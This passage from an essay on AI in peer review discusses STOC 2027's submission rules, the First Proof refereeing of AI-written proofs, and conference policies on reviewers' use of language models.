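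From these results, Jayaram and colleagues conclude that automatically running a model once on each new preprint would have caught more than half of the errors before submission. That assumes the authors would have recognized the correct flag among the others and accepted it. A better trial would give feedback to a random half of the authors who asked for it, then have specialists check both groups' submitted versions for errors.

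Conferences have expanded the program without such a trial. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites positive feedback from STOC and ICML as the reason for offering it at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference.

### STOC's rules for 2027

The committee for STOC 2027 changed its rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and possibly many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions.

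Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. The total still exceeded the predicted range, although it might have been higher without this limit. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would read about 50, compared with 24 when there were 800 submissions. Hahnel (2026) reports in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* that submissions to SODA, another theory conference, rose by 50% in a year, and that in October 2026 the preprint repository arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

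Authors submitting to STOC 2027 must also give their names and let the organizers post their papers publicly, partly so that reviewers can use language models without breaching confidentiality. The call for papers requires authors to consent to this use and leaves reviewers responsible for their reports. Reviewers may use models to check correctness, look for previous work and understand technical points, but they must still evaluate the paper themselves. Their reports will include a section on how they used AI, which could provide some of the missing evidence on how referees use critics.

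Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors are not allowed to use the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers can use it to judge whether the authors understand their work, which a critic cannot tell from the paper. It is a weak test of correctness, because an author can give a clear talk about a flawed proof.

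### First Proof's referees

First Proof, which supplied several of the tests of critics described earlier, also gives some idea of how people referee proofs written by AI. In the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their unpublished work and gave anyone a week to prove them. Nobody formally graded the answers. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, six proofs by a Google DeepMind system seemed correct, but experts disagreed about one of them.

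The organizers found the answers unexpectedly hard to judge. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some solutions were "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". Models overstated what a cited theorem proved, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, an organizer, said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make some of these mistakes. A referee could miss them, because referees may read the routine parts of a paper quickly once its author seems competent.

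*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers recruited 30 expert referees for the second round and gave each of them modest research funding. Four AI systems produced 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each. The organizers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and sent each solution to two or three referees. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June. They could ask each other to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. An editorial board then combined their recommendations into a single verdict. The published procedure does not mention referees using models.

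The referees gave each solution one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. Some were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones, so the organizers gave them a test. An error was minor if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to review the correction. A critic could use the same test to sort its flags, which would help a referee decide where to start.

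If the referees did all their work at the meeting, they spent between half and three-quarters of a day on each report. At that rate, two reports on each STOC 2027 submission would take at least 1,700 working days, even if every paper were only 12 pages long.

At least one system earned one of the top two ratings on seven of the ten problems. Like Idrissi, the referees noticed that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. Several solutions to a geometry problem copied phrases and labels from a paper by the problem's author without citing it, which a critic that looked only for invalid steps would have missed.

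Judging difficulty also took specialist knowledge. One problem had taken its authors several days to solve, but a referee pointed out that an expert in two earlier bodies of work could have solved it in a few hours.

The final verdicts don't show how often the referees disagreed. But from about 30 solutions by three of the systems, Barkallah and colleagues selected the 16 that all the referees had rated essentially flawless or all had rated as needing major revisions. The referees therefore disagreed about at most about half of the solutions, and possibly fewer, because they may have all asked for minor revisions on some of the rest.

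Referees disagree about papers written by people too. Jayaram and colleagues report that two committees at the 2021 NeurIPS conference independently judged the same submissions and made different decisions on 23% of them. They would have disagreed on about 35% if both had accepted papers at random. The decisions also depended on interest and novelty, so the 23% figure doesn't show how often referees disagree about whether a proof is correct.

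In the third round, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organizers counted a solution as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. This average can hide disagreement, since a solution with two referees would pass if one gave it 1 and the other gave it 0. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra seven.

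Correct proofs were not always well written. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition, so at least two of its correct proofs must have been poorly written. Only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions had adequate citations, compared with 7 of ProofCouncil's.

These rounds were easier to referee than journal submissions in one respect, because the organizers already had a human solution to every problem, whereas a journal editor usually has only the submitted proof.

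### Rules for reviewers

Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use a critic. ICML had two policies for 2026. One banned the use of models in reviewing, and the other allowed only tools that limit how long they store papers and do not train on them. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, warns that it may reject the submissions of reviewers who violate its rules. The table compares these rules with STOC's.

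| Conference | Permitted uses | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|---|
| STOC 2027 | Checking correctness and previous work, understanding technical points | Replacing the reviewer's judgment |
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | None | All use in reviewing |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Understanding the paper and related work, polishing the review | Asking for strengths, weaknesses or key points, or having a model outline or write the review |
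| AISTATS 2027 | Not listed | Delegating judgment or critique, generating reviews, entering confidential papers into tools that do not protect privacy |

Under ICML's permissive policy, a reviewer of the lines proof could ask a model to explain the induction hypothesis. But asking the model to find the faulty step would apparently break the policy, because a faulty step is a weakness. The same request would be legitimate at STOC.

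Bans are also hard to enforce. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by Pangram, a company that detects AI-written text, that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full, in violation of the conference's policies. When reviewers hide their use of a critic, the editor also can't tell which objections a person has checked.

### Who should run the check

Craven argues that authors should run a model on their papers before submitting them. The authors, rather than an unpaid referee, then deal with the false alarms. Hahnel also wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask others to. But Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing the obvious faults can make weak papers look stronger, so referees may have to work harder to tell them from good ones. Even so, deliberately leaving in errors that a model could find would waste referees' time.

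Castillo-Ramirez would go further and have journals offer a check at submission, with referees examining any concrete objections it produces. This would also cover authors who don't run a check themselves. But a referee who examined only those objections would miss any errors the critic missed.

The two proposals also overlap, because running the same model again at the journal will add little once authors have fixed what it found. The journal would do better to use a different model and have referees read the central argument before they see its flags.

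False alarms would also take up referees' time. Jayaram and colleagues note that reviewers could end up verifying the AI's review instead of the paper. For a hypothetical repository run by AI, they suggest that authors answer a critic's objections point by point. A journal could also ask for such answers, then send the referee only the objections the author disputes, along with the author's answers. But an author who wrongly believes the proof is correct might argue convincingly against a valid objection, so the referee would still need to check the disputed step.

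#### Confidentiality

According to *Should a language model review your paper?*, an author gives an editor an unpublished manuscript in confidence, and a referee who pastes it into a commercial chatbot breaks that trust. *The role of LLMs in academic reviewing*, from the computer systems society SIGOPS, suggests that publishers host private models for their reviewers. STOC's solution is to make the submissions public. That removes most of the objection for authors willing to post their papers, but a journal that accepts confidential manuscripts would still need a private system.

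#### Responsibility

A model's false objection can lead to the rejection of a sound paper, and the model cannot be held responsible. STOC holds the human reviewer responsible, but Jayaram and colleagues think that reviewers who have hidden their use of AI might defend a false objection to protect their authority. They suggest letting authors mark an objection as invented, which would trigger a further review.

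Some evidence supports giving models a larger role. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better on every measure they used than human reviews that editors and authors considered unusually good. But two other comparisons they cite, both from medical journals, reached opposite conclusions from each other. None of the three comparisons was about mathematics, and a review can be detailed and useful without finding the one false step in a proof.

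#### Dependence on AI companies

Some people object to relying on AI companies at all, as readers of Gehrunger's post on Proofs and Prompts did. Supporters of checks can reply that a journal could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. This would also help with confidentiality.

A critic built on an open-weight model might be weaker. In First Proof's third round, the system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems. Solving a problem differs from checking a proof, so the gap between open and closed critics may be smaller. The best closed system cost $1,888 for the ten problems, and the organizers worry that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research. Google currently gives PAT to authors for free, but a journal that relied on such a tool for refereeing would need another plan if the company withdrew it or started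 charging.
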